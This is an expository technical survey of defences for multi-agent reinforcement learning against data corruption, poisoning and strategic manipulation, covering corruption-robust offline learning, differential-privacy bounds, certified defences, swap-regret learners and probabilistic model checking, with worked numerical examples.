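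*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against an attacker who can alter at most a fraction ε of the samples, with ε below one half. Each of the m samples contains two recorded episodes of H steps and, for each of the n agents, a label stating which episode that agent prefers. The attacker sees the whole clean dataset before choosing what to change, and can alter both episodes and labels. The paper also assumes that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features.

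The aim is a joint policy with a small Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone:

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

The basic algorithm has three steps.

1. Fit a reward function for each agent with a trimmed likelihood method, which leaves out the samples that fit worst.
2. For each joint policy, make an optimistic estimate of what each agent could get by deviating and a pessimistic estimate of what it gets by complying, using regression that tolerates outliers.
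3. Choose the joint policy with the smallest total difference between the two estimates. With high probability, this total is at least as large as the true gap.

How well this works depends on what the clean data covers. Under uniform coverage, the data varies enough in every direction of the feature space to estimate all the rewards and transitions. Unilateral coverage requires only data on one Nash equilibrium and on every deviation from it by a single agent. Suppose the equilibrium is that the robot waits at the crossing and the cart goes. The data must then also include cases where both go and cases where both wait, but not cases where the robot goes and the cart waits. Data on the equilibrium alone would not be enough, because the algorithm could not determine whether an agent would gain by deviating.

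| Solution | Coverage | Error from corruption | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | Nearly proportional to ε | Intractable |
| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | Proportional to √ε | Intractable |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | Proportional to √ε | Quasi-polynomial |

Under unilateral coverage, the error from corruption scales with √ε, where ε is the fraction of samples corrupted. With 1% of samples corrupted, √ε is 0.1, and halving the error means cutting the corrupted fraction to a quarter. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) had already treated the single-agent case, and Nika and colleagues match the best rate known there. Nobody has shown whether √ε is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage, the weaker coverage assumption.

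Unilateral coverage also requires a different first step. Many reward functions may be consistent with the data, so the algorithm looks for the one that makes the gap largest, then picks a policy with a small gap under it. The search depends on how the gap changes with the rewards, which in turn depends on an equilibrium the algorithm has not yet found. Nika and colleagues instead use the average difference in features between the two sets of recorded episodes. This estimate is biased, but they prove that it is accurate enough for the √ε rate.

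The first two algorithms are intractable because they have to evaluate every joint policy. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states have about a million deterministic joint policies for a single step. The third algorithm seeks only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal selects every agent's action and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. This guarantee is weaker because an agent might still gain by disobeying after seeing its own instruction. The running time includes a term of order (nd)^(log(1/ε)), which grows as the assumed corruption ε falls. For three agents (n = 3) and ten features (d = 10), using natural logarithms, this term is about 6 million at ε = 1% and 40 trillion at ε = 0.01%.

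The bounds themselves are loose. The one for uniform coverage is of order

Hn · (e^H/ξ_R + H√d/ξ_P) · ε

plus a sampling error that shrinks with 1/√m. This leaves out a factor that grows slowly as ε falls. The constants ξ_R and ξ_P measure how well the data covers rewards and transitions. The factor e^H resembles the one in the bounds for Pessimistic Median of MLEs, and is missing from the paper's summary of its bounds. It arises because a label reveals little about the size of a reward difference once one episode is much better than the other.

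In this model, each agent's value lies between −H√d and H√d, so the gap cannot exceed 2nH√d. With ten steps and ten features, and ignoring constant factors, the bound for uniform coverage passes this maximum at about 0.1% corruption, even with the best possible coverage. The bound for unilateral coverage has no exponential factor, but passes the maximum at about 0.03% if both of its coverage constants equal 1. The theorems therefore establish how errors grow with corruption, but do not give a useful numerical limit for a problem of this size. Nika and colleagues report no experiments, so it is also unclear how the algorithms perform in practice.

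Even a gap of zero would not rule out harm. Suppose two vehicles pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but keeping right takes them close to a walkway. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria if the vehicles' rewards ignore pedestrians. An attacker could use corrupted data to move the algorithm from keeping left to keeping right, and the gap would stay at zero.

### Differential privacy limits harm for any aim

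The factor of e^η by which differential privacy limits one contributor's effect on any outcome also applies to harm. Papers on privacy usually write ε for η. Let D be the clean dataset and D′ the same dataset after one contributor has altered their part. If the learning rule picks policy π with probability Pr(π | D), and h(π) is the probability of harm when π runs, then

Pr(harm | D′) = Σ over π of Pr(π | D′) h(π) ≤ e^η · Σ over π of Pr(π | D) h(π) = e^η · Pr(harm | D)

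The guarantee of McSherry and Talwar holds for any aim the attacker has, including a harmful one, because the argument does not depend on the attacker's preferences. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) also gives the converse. A rule that limits the change in expected utility by this factor for every non-negative utility function must be differentially private, because one possible utility function is 1 if a given event happens and 0 otherwise.

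With η = 0.5, the factor is 1.65, so one contributor can raise a 1% probability of harm to at most 1.65%. If several contributors collude, we can bound their combined effect by changing their data one person at a time and multiplying the factors. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this argument to prove that an attacker who changes k items can shift any non-negative expected cost by at most a factor of e^(kη).

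| Colluding contributors | Factor | Upper bound on a 1% harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 12.2% |
| 9 | 90 | 90% |
| 10 | 148 | None below 100% |

For ten contributors, applying the same inequality to the probability that no harm occurs limits the probability of harm to 99.3%, which is no more useful. McSherry and Talwar describe private mechanisms as automatically resilient to coalitions, but this resilience weakens exponentially with coalition size. To hold ten colluders to a factor of 1.65, the designer would have to reduce η to 0.05.

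A small vote shows that corrupted data's influence can come close to the bound. Suppose 100 contributors each vote for policy A or policy B, and B is harmful. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism picks each policy with probability proportional to e^(η × votes/2). With η = 0.5, 60 votes for A and 40 for B, it picks B with probability 0.67%. If one of A's voters switches, this rises to 1.10%, almost the full factor of 1.65 that the bound allows. If ten switch, the vote is tied and the probability is 50%.

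The protection also means that the private rule sometimes picks B at 60 to 40 even if everybody is honest, which an ordinary majority vote would never do. Lowering η to 0.05 would limit the ten colluders' influence, but the rule would then pick B 38% of the time on honest votes. More contributors would help. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions and η = 0.05, the rule would again pick B 0.67% of the time.

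A privacy claim may cover single items rather than people, which can greatly weaken the bound on one person's influence. If η = 0.5 applies to each comparison and one labeler supplies 100 comparisons, that labeler's factor is e^50. To limit a person's influence, the rule has to be private with respect to everything that person contributed, including data submitted under other names.

Second, many methods only satisfy a weaker definition that adds a small constant δ to the probability limit for each change. A harmful event that is impossible with clean data stays impossible under the strict definition, but under the weaker one, with η = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, ten changes can raise its probability to as much as 0.23%. Ma and colleagues also conclude that the weaker definition protects less against poisoning.

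All of these limits are also relative to the probability of harm under clean data, which an operator cannot measure with only the altered data.

### Certificates for reinforcement learning

*COPA* (2022) presented the first certified defence against poisoning for general offline reinforcement learning. It divides the data into parts, trains a policy on each and has the policies vote on every action, so a poisoned episode can affect only the votes of policies trained on it. To certify the total reward, COPA searches every course a game could take under poisoning. This search works only for discrete actions and deterministic environments, and it quickly becomes too large as games get longer.

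Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy instead. Their training program adds random noise to the updates. They repeat the training to get 50 policies and test these to estimate the average reward J under clean data. If the reward lies between 0 and b, poisoned training gives an average of at least

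e^(−η) · (J − bδ)

Here η and δ apply to all the permitted changes together. If δ is ignored, guaranteeing half the clean reward requires η to be at most 0.69. The experiments mostly use a related definition, Rényi differential privacy, which allows a tighter bound on the privacy lost over many updates and therefore gives tighter certificates.

In the Atari game Freeway, Liu and colleagues certify a loss of less than 50% with up to 7.17% of recorded episodes poisoned, or about 70 of 976. In Breakout, the figure is 2.05%, or about 75 of 3,648. They report that COPA tolerates less than 0.01% in both games for the same loss. The comparison is approximate because COPA certifies individual runs and required shortened games, with 400 steps instead of 2,000 in Freeway.

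A second certificate covers single actions. Suppose 90% of the policies brake in some state and 10% accelerate. With η = 0.5, and ignoring δ and sampling error, poisoning can reduce the braking share to about 55% at worst and raise the accelerating share to 16.5% at most, so the majority still brakes. The certificate fails once e^η reaches 3, when both limits are 30%. It shows only that poisoning would not change the action, so it would also certify a policy that always accelerates.

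More noise improves these certificates but reduces the reward. The figures below are for DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Noise level | Reward without poisoning | Poisoned episodes tolerated per action, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 20.1 | No certificate |
| Freeway | 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 385.4 | No certificate |
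| Breakout | 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

The reward certificate compares clean and poisoned training at the same noise level, so the certified loss does not include the loss from the noise itself. In Breakout at noise level 2, the policy loses 30% of its reward from the noise alone.

Liu and colleagues certify a minimum reward, but their argument also limits expected harm to at most e^η times the clean level plus bδ, where b is now the greatest possible harm. Their experiments involve single agents, but the privacy argument extends to several, since harm in the whole game still depends on the data only through the trained policies. The argument also covers an opponent who studies the finished policy and then plays as harmfully as possible. If h(π) is the worst harm any opponent can cause against π, the expected value of h(π) under strict privacy also rises by at most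 a factor of e^η. An opponent whose play generates much of the training data is harder to limit, because each of its episodes counts as a change.

### Paying agents to report honest updates

In some systems, agents keep their data private and train a shared model by exchanging updates. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies networks that do this without a central server. Each agent repeatedly averages its model parameters with those of its neighbours and adjusts them along a gradient, the direction that improves the fit to its own data. An agent can pull the shared model towards its own data by exaggerating its gradient.

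Suppose five agents want to estimate the average of their five local means. If one agent multiplies its gradients by 6, the shared estimate eventually moves halfway from the true average to that agent's own mean. The agent's squared error falls to a quarter of what it was, but the group's average squared error rises.

Chen and Wang discourage this with payments between neighbours. After each round, both agents in a pair compute how abruptly each one's parameters changed course, measured by

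‖θₜ₊₁ − 2θₜ + θₜ₋₁‖²

where θₜ is an agent's parameter vector in round t. The agent with the larger value pays the other an amount proportional to the difference. If the values are 9 and 4 and the price is 0.1 per unit, the payment is 0.5. Both agents already have the numbers they need, so neither has to trust the other's calculation, and the payments always sum to zero across the network.

If the other agents are honest, an agent's total expected gain from manipulation stays below a fixed limit no matter how long training lasts. The model also converges to the exact optimum even if agents use the small manipulations that remain profitable. These results require convex objectives, which neural networks generally do not have. In experiments with neural networks, five agents were arranged in a ring and two of them manipulated. A high enough price still made honesty the most profitable choice.

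The scheme does not limit an agent that wants to ruin the model. The theorems consider only agents that care about their own payoff and that exaggerate their gradients or add zero-mean noise. A saboteur could reverse its gradients and accept the cost. Chen and Wang exclude such saboteurs, and note that they might earn money by always using very small gradients, since the neighbour with the larger change pays. Private training would limit a saboteur's influence whatever it sent, if the privacy guarantee covered all of its updates together. However, the added noise would generally prevent the exact convergence that the payments preserve.

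## Policies that keep learning while others play against them

An opponent can change what a policy learns by choosing moves that its learning rule responds to, without altering any stored data. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps adjusting its policy while it works, and the delivery cart's owner knows its learning rule. The owner can then choose the cart's moves for their effect on the robot's future behaviour as well as for their immediate result.

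### Regret and the Stackelberg value

Most of the theory concerns a single-state game that a learner and an opponent repeat for T rounds. In round t the opponent plays aₜ, the learner plays bₜ, and the learner gets u_L(aₜ, bₜ). Regret is how much better the learner would have done with different choices against the same moves by the opponent.

External regret compares the learner with the best single action:

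max over b of Σₜ [u_L(aₜ, b) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)]

Swap regret compares it with the best rule π for replacing each action by another:

max over π of Σₜ [u_L(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)]

A learner has high swap regret if, for example, it would have gained a lot by playing Mid every time it played Right. A learner is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average external regret per round tends to zero. It is no-swap-regret if its swap regret, which is never smaller than its external regret, also grows more slowly than T.

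The Stackelberg value V is what the opponent can get by committing to one mixed action α, meaning fixed probabilities for its actions, when the learner best responds and breaks ties in the opponent's favour:

V = max over α, and over best responses b to α, of u_O(α, b)

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent can earn as close to V per round as it likes against any no-regret learner by repeating one mixed action. The result assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of its other actions does at least as well whatever the opponent does. The opponent might earn more than V by changing its strategy over time.

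### A strategy that changes halfway

The game below is from Deng and colleagues, with 0.01 replacing a small payoff that depends on the learning algorithm. The opponent picks the row and the learner picks the column. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the opponent more than 0 on average.

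Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | |

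The learner plays Right for about 4,950 rounds, and the opponent gets 2 each time, which averages to 0.99 per round over all rounds. Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it until the end because it did poorly in the first half.

The learner's external regret is zero, because its total payoff is 0 and no single action would have earned more. Its swap regret is about 4,950, because switching to Mid would have gained it 1 in every round where it played Right.

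Deng and colleagues prove that this attack works against every mean-based algorithm, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total reward so far is well below the best action's. This class includes common versions of Multiplicative Weights, Follow the Perturbed Leader and EXP3, which are all standard no-regret algorithms.

The attack cannot succeed in a constant-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses, or when the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the gain from swapping them equals the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second, so low external regret implies low swap regret. In a one-state repeated game, any no-regret algorithm therefore protects a robot that can only go or wait from this kind of manipulation.

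### Why low swap regret prevents this

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to turn a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, which Hartline presents step by step in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy recommends probabilities for all the actions. The learner then chooses its own probabilities so that picking a copy with them and following its recommendation gives each action the same probability as before. For example, with two actions, if copy 1 recommends action 1 with probability 0.9 and copy 2 recommends it with probability 0.3, the learner plays action 1 with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each copy learns from the payoffs of all the actions, weighted by the probability the learner gave to that copy's action in that round.

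In the example game, the copy for Right has almost no data from the first half. Soon after the learner starts playing Right, this copy has enough data to recommend Mid, which yields a higher reward. The opponent then gets −2 per round instead of 2.

The proof that such a learner holds the opponent to V has four steps.

1. Group the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let α_b be the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner played b.
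2. If b is a best response to α_b, the opponent's average payoff in that group is at most V, by the definition of V.
3. If b falls short of the best response by r_b per round, the learner would have gained r_b per round by replacing b throughout the group. This gain counts towards its swap regret.
4. The most that the opponent can get while b is within r_b of a best response is the solution of a linear program, and it is at most V + C·r_b for some constant C that depends on the game. Averaging over the groups limits the opponent to V + C·r, where r is the learner's swap regret per round.

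As r tends to zero, the limit tends to V. The fourth step follows Hartline. The original proof by Deng and colleagues instead divides by the smallest shortfall, which leaves a gap because that shortfall could shrink as T grows.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of rewards, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than V·T against it. A learner therefore needs low swap regret to be protected in all games. The proof uses a game in which the opponent has 2^N actions if the learner has N, so an algorithm with high swap regret may not be exploitable in every game.

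### What the theorem implies for harm

The limit holds for every payoff function the opponent may have, and the learner does not need to know which one it is. In these papers, the payoff is the opponent's own gain, but a direct inference from their theorem is that it can also be harm. Let h(a, b) be the probability of harm when the opponent plays a and the learner plays b. Against a no-swap-regret learner, no strategy can push the long-run average of h above the Stackelberg value for harm, which is the most that a fixed mixed action can cause.

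Suppose harm occurs with probability 1/2 whenever the learner plays Left, with certainty when Bottom meets Right, and never otherwise. These probabilities are the opponent's payoffs from the table plus 2, divided by 4, so the opponent's optimal strategies are the same. An opponent who changes strategy halfway through causes harm in about 75% of rounds against a mean-based learner, while the limit against a no-swap-regret learner is 50%. A designer who knows both payoff tables can calculate this limit in advance by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions.

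A limit of 50% is hardly safe. The opponent can reach it by playing Top in every round, because the learner's best response to Top is Left. A better no-regret algorithm would not lower the limit. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that every long-run average outcome an opponent can achieve against a no-swap-regret learner is also achievable against any other no-regret learner, again if no action is weakly dominated.

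To reduce harm further, the designer has to change the learner's game. If the designer subtracts twice the probability of harm from the learner's payoffs, Left is never a best response, and Right is a best response only when the opponent plays Bottom at most a quarter of the time. The limit then falls from 50% to 25%. If the designer removes Left and Right from the learner's options, the limit falls to zero.

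An opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find the most harmful commitment by trial. Low swap regret can make this search easier. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), an opponent can get within ε of the Stackelberg value against any no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε, but needs exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners.

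### Private information and several moves

In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, called its type. For instance, the robot might know whether it is carrying a load, while the cart does not. In an extensive-form game such as poker, the players make several moves in sequence. Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not guarantee a learner's safety. Mansour and colleagues give a Bayesian game in which an opponent still earns more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner.

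Swap regret has no obvious definition here. Suppose the robot goes half the time when loaded and half the time when empty. It could be mixing "always go" and "always wait" equally, or "go only when loaded" and "go only when empty". A rule that replaces one of these plans with another has different effects under the two descriptions.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues solve this problem with a measure called profile swap regret. Write the learner's strategy in round t as a vector xₜ and the opponent's as yₜ, and average the products of their entries over all rounds:

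φ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ ⊗ yₜ

In these games, φ determines both players' average payoffs. It can be written as a weighted average of situations in which the learner plays some fixed x against some fixed y. Each way of writing it gives an average, with the same weights, of how much the learner could gain by best responding in each situation. Profile swap regret is T times the smallest such average.

A learner is non-manipulable exactly when its profile swap regret is low. If this regret is zero, the average play is equivalent to a mix of situations in which the learner best responds. The opponent gets at most V in each of them, and so at most V overall. If the regret grows in proportion to T, then for some payoff function the opponent beats V in the same game against the same learner.

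The basic algorithm tracks the gap between actual play and the set of such mixes. In every round it chooses a strategy that will not push the accumulated gap further in its current direction, whatever the opponent does. The squared length of the gap then grows by at most a constant per round, so after T rounds the gap is at most proportional to √T. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give a version that runs in polynomial time. The opponent's total gain over the Stackelberg value is at most of order √(dT), where d is the dimension of the learner's strategies times that of the opponent's.

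However, computing the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. The efficient algorithm keeps this regret low without calculating it. An auditor who has only a log of the game generally cannot calculate it, so they would instead have to check that the learner ran the algorithm.

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler algorithm that also keeps profile swap regret low. It solves one two-player zero-sum game per round, whereas the earlier methods repeatedly called the slow ellipsoid algorithm. For linear swap regret, a weaker measure covering only linear replacement rules, its bound is of order d√T, where d is now the dimension of the learner's strategies alone. The previous efficient algorithm's bound was of order at least d⁴√T, which is a thousand times larger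 when d is 10, ignoring constants. The new bound requires first rescaling the set of strategies, which may be slow.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The constant C in the limit V + C·r can be very large. In an example from Hartline, if the opponent plays Up, Left gives the opponent 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the opponent 0 and the learner a small amount ε. If the opponent plays Down, both get 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response is Right whenever the opponent plays Up with any positive probability. But a learner that plays Left against Up loses only ε each time. If ε = 0.001 and the opponent always plays Up, a learner that plays Left half the time has a swap regret of only 0.0005 per round but gives the opponent 0.5 per round.

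Hartline also bounds swap regret per round by 2h√(k ln k / T) after T rounds, for k actions and payoffs between 0 and h. Suppose the opponent has a third action that gives the learner 1, so h is 1. It then takes about 550 million rounds before the bound guarantees that the opponent gains at most 0.1 per round.

This slowness arises partly because the learner's regret shrinks with its own stakes, while the opponent's gain does not. The gap-tracking algorithm of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues directly controls the distance to best-response play, and it bounds the opponent's gain by 2√(d/T) per round whatever the learner's stakes. In the same game, where the opponent has three actions and the learner has two, d is 6, and 2,400 rounds reduce the bound to 0.1.

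To use this algorithm, the learner must know its own payoff table and observe what the opponent plays, but many reinforcement learning programs observe only rewards. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in games with types or several moves, a learner with access only to its own rewards must keep a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, low to be non-manipulable.

Even the faster bound allows a lot of harm. For the game with Top and Bottom, it is about 0.049 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the designer had changed the payoffs so that no fixed commitment could cause harm, the bound would still allow about 490 harmful events in those rounds. The bound may be good enough for frequent, minor harms such as delays at a crossing, but not for an accident that must never happen.

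### Several learners at once

All of these guarantees concern one learner and one opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent may still be able to manipulate several learners together, even if each has low swap regret, because learners that choose independently within each round can become correlated over time. For example, two robots that both go left in even rounds and right in odd rounds match every time, while two that independently choose left or right with equal probability would match only half the time. An opponent that influences what the robots learn can create such patterns and benefit from them.

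If the learners share random numbers that the opponent cannot see, they can act as a single player, so the two-player theory applies. This may be practical for a fleet with one owner, but it is hardly practical for competing firms.

Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that work without shared randomness, give each learner low swap regret, and together leave the opponent nothing to gain from changing its strategy over time. In each round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, and each plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. They need to know one another's payoffs, but not the opponent's. The joint guarantee holds only if every learner follows the protocol, but an extended version keeps each learner's own swap regret low even if another learner deviates.

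Computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this difficulty. They take any game between two learners and add an opponent whose payoff is the amount one learner could gain by switching to another action. The opponent earns nothing only if the learners are at a Nash equilibrium, so any algorithm that kept the opponent's payoff close to zero would find an approximate equilibrium. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every game.

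The inference from the two-player case still holds for a harmful opponent, who can do as much damage with a fixed mixed action as with any other strategy. The worst case is now the most harmful Nash equilibrium that can arise among the learners when the opponent commits to a mixed action.

### Q-learners and Markov games

Q-learning, one of the most common reinforcement learning methods, keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. With a single state and no discounted future, and a fraction of 0.1, the update is

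Q ← Q + 0.1 × (reward − Q)

Suppose the robot estimates that going is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0, and always picks the better option. If the cart blocks it, the robot gets −1. After four blocked attempts, its estimate for going falls to 0.35, 0.215, 0.094 and finally −0.016. From then on the robot waits. If it never tries going again, those four blocked attempts have given the cart permanent priority, and the robot would not notice if the cart became willing to give way. If the robot sometimes tries going at random, the cart can keep its priority by blocking just those attempts.

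Hartline notes that stateless Q-learning is related to the rule of always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far. In the worst case, that rule has an external regret of about 1/2 per round when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Stateless Q-learners may therefore fail to guarantee even low external regret, the weaker of the two regret guarantees.

In 2024, Yuksel Arslantas, Ege Yuceel and Muhammed Sayin studied how much an opponent can gain by knowing a Q-learner's algorithm. They treat the learner's estimates as the state of a decision problem that the opponent solves. The estimates are continuous, so they round these values to a grid and bound the resulting error. The opponent of a mean-based learner faces a similar problem, in which the state is the total payoff of each of the learner's actions. Deng and colleagues left open how to solve that problem in general. Both lines of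 work describe how well an attacker can do against a particular learner, but neither provides a defence.

Learned policies are much harder to protect in general Markov games, where moves also change the state. In principle, the theory of profile swap regret would apply, because a Markov game of fixed length is an extensive-form game with a separate decision for each possible history. But with ten states and two actions per player, there are about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps. In 2022, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Chi Jin proved that competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight can require exponentially many episodes if the opponent is unrestricted and does not reveal its policies. This obstacle also applies to swap regret, which is a stricter standard.

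### Users who mislead their own agents

A learning agent usually gets its goals from a user, and the user may do better by misstating them. Suppose two firms each use a no-regret agent to play this game, with firm 1 choosing the row.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both firms report their true payoffs, agent 1 learns to play A, which is better than B by 1 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 then learns to play L, and firm 1 gets 2. If firm 1 instead tells its agent that B is worth 2 more than it is, the agent learns to play B. Agent 2 responds with R, and firm 1 gets 3. The lie commits firm 1 to B, and it works just as well if both agents have low swap regret. That guarantee applies only to the payoffs a learner is given, so it gives the learner's user no reason to report them truthfully.

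Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed in 2022 that users of learning agents generally have incentives to misreport to their own agents. In related work on repeated auctions, they found that users of regret-minimising agents may gain by misreporting their valuations in second-price auctions, whereas honest reporting was a dominant strategy in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. This reverses the textbook result that the second-price auction is the strategyproof one. In a second-price auction, all losing bids earn the bidder nothing, so a losing agent has no reason to learn to bid its true value. The price the winner pays then depends on how the losing agent happened to learn.

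### When manipulation benefits both sides

Being manipulable does not always hurt the learner. In the game with Top and Bottom, the learner gets about 0 whether the opponent changes halfway or plays its Stackelberg commitment. In other games, manipulation leaves the learner better off.

Suppose an operator hires a contractor whose software learns how much effort to put in. A successful delivery is worth 100 to the operator, who can pay the contractor for each success.

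| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 9 |
| High | 70% | 21 |

The operator's best fixed policy is to pay nothing. The contractor then exerts low effort, and the operator gets 30 per round. To induce medium effort, the operator must pay 45 per success, which leaves it 27.5 per round. High effort requires 60 per success and leaves it 28.

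If the contractor's software is mean-based, the operator can pay 60 for the first three quarters of the rounds and nothing after that. If ties are broken in the operator's favour, the contractor puts in high effort at first and medium effort in the last quarter, because medium effort still does better than low effort on its record of past payments. The operator's average rises to 33.5. The contractor gets 21 per round in the first phase and loses 9 per round in the second, for an average of 13.5 instead of 0. Guru Guruganesh and colleagues proved in 2024 that the best strategy against a mean-based agent has this form when each task either succeeds or fails, and that it can leave both sides better off than the best fixed contract.

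A no-swap-regret contractor would have stopped making the medium effort soon after the payments ended, so the operator would have had no reason to make the payments, and the contractor would have earned nothing. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that for every learner whose profile swap regret grows in proportion to T, some opponent exists against which a learner with low profile swap regret would have earned strictly more. Which learner is better for its user therefore depends on the opponents, and a designer who wants to limit harm usually cannot choose them.

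## Checking a finished policy against every adversary strategy

A program can check a finished policy against every adversary strategy in a model by computing the policy's harm bound, the highest probability of harm that any of those strategies achieves. This technique is called probabilistic model checking and has four steps.

1. Write the harmful event as a formula.
2. Build the game: its states, each side's actions and the probability of each next state.
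3. Fix the learned policy, so that only the adversary still has choices.
4. Compute the adversary's highest probability of making the formula true.

### The formula

Suppose every state in which harm has happened carries the label "harm". In the usual notation, F harm means play eventually reaches such a state, F≤10 harm means it does so within ten steps, and G ¬harm means it never does. An "until" operator expresses the order of events, for example that the cart blocks the exit until the robot's battery is empty.

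Strategic logics also express who can bring an event about. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥p [ F harm ]

means that coalition A can force harm with probability at least p. The coalition may be one adversary or several acting together. If D stands for all the other players, the formula is true when

there is a σ_A such that, for every σ_D, Pr(F harm | σ_A, σ_D) ≥ p

The formula is false if, for every σ_A, there is a σ_D that keeps the probability below p. Read literally, this lets the others choose σ_D after they learn σ_A, but the order makes no difference in finite turn-based games. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, note that the highest probability A can guarantee equals the lowest limit the others can enforce on it. If the formula is false, the others therefore have a single strategy that keeps the probability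 below p whatever A does, though the learned policy may not be that strategy.

### Fixing the policy

Suppose the cart has got the robot into state a and pushes into its path. The robot can brake, with a 0.2 probability of collision, or swerve, with a 0.05 probability. Otherwise the encounter ends safely. If the model leaves the robot's choice open, the cart can force a collision with probability at most 0.05, so the formula is false for p = 0.1. However, the learned policy always brakes, so the cart causes a collision with probability 0.2 against it.

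To fix the policy, the program deletes every robot action that the policy does not choose. If the policy chooses at random, the program averages over its choices:

P_π(s′ | s, x) = Σ over b of π(b | s) P(s′ | s, x, b)

where x is the adversary's action and b is the robot's.

Value iteration, the step-by-step recursion behind the harm bound, then computes the probability of harm. In a game, each update takes the maximum over actions where the adversary moves and the minimum where the others move. With a fixed policy, the others have only one action at each move, so only the maxima matter and the game becomes a decision problem with the adversary as its only player.

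This works directly only if the policy is memoryless, meaning its choice depends on the current state alone. If the choice also depends on the last three observations, with ten possible values each, the model needs up to 1,000 times as many states. A recurrent neural network carries a vector of real numbers from step to step, which generally gives the model too many states to list.

The maximum over actions covers every adversary strategy, including those that use randomness or remember the whole history. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so remembering the history helps the adversary only by showing how many steps remain.

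### A patient adversary

Before the encounter, in state n, the cart can push or wait. Pushing leads to state a with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a safe end. Waiting leads to state a with probability 0.1, and otherwise play stays in n. In state a, pushing causes harm with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads to a safe end. A cart that pushes at once therefore causes harm with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

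| Decisions left | Push in n | Wait in n | Best value at n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.074 = 0.0866 | 0.0866 |

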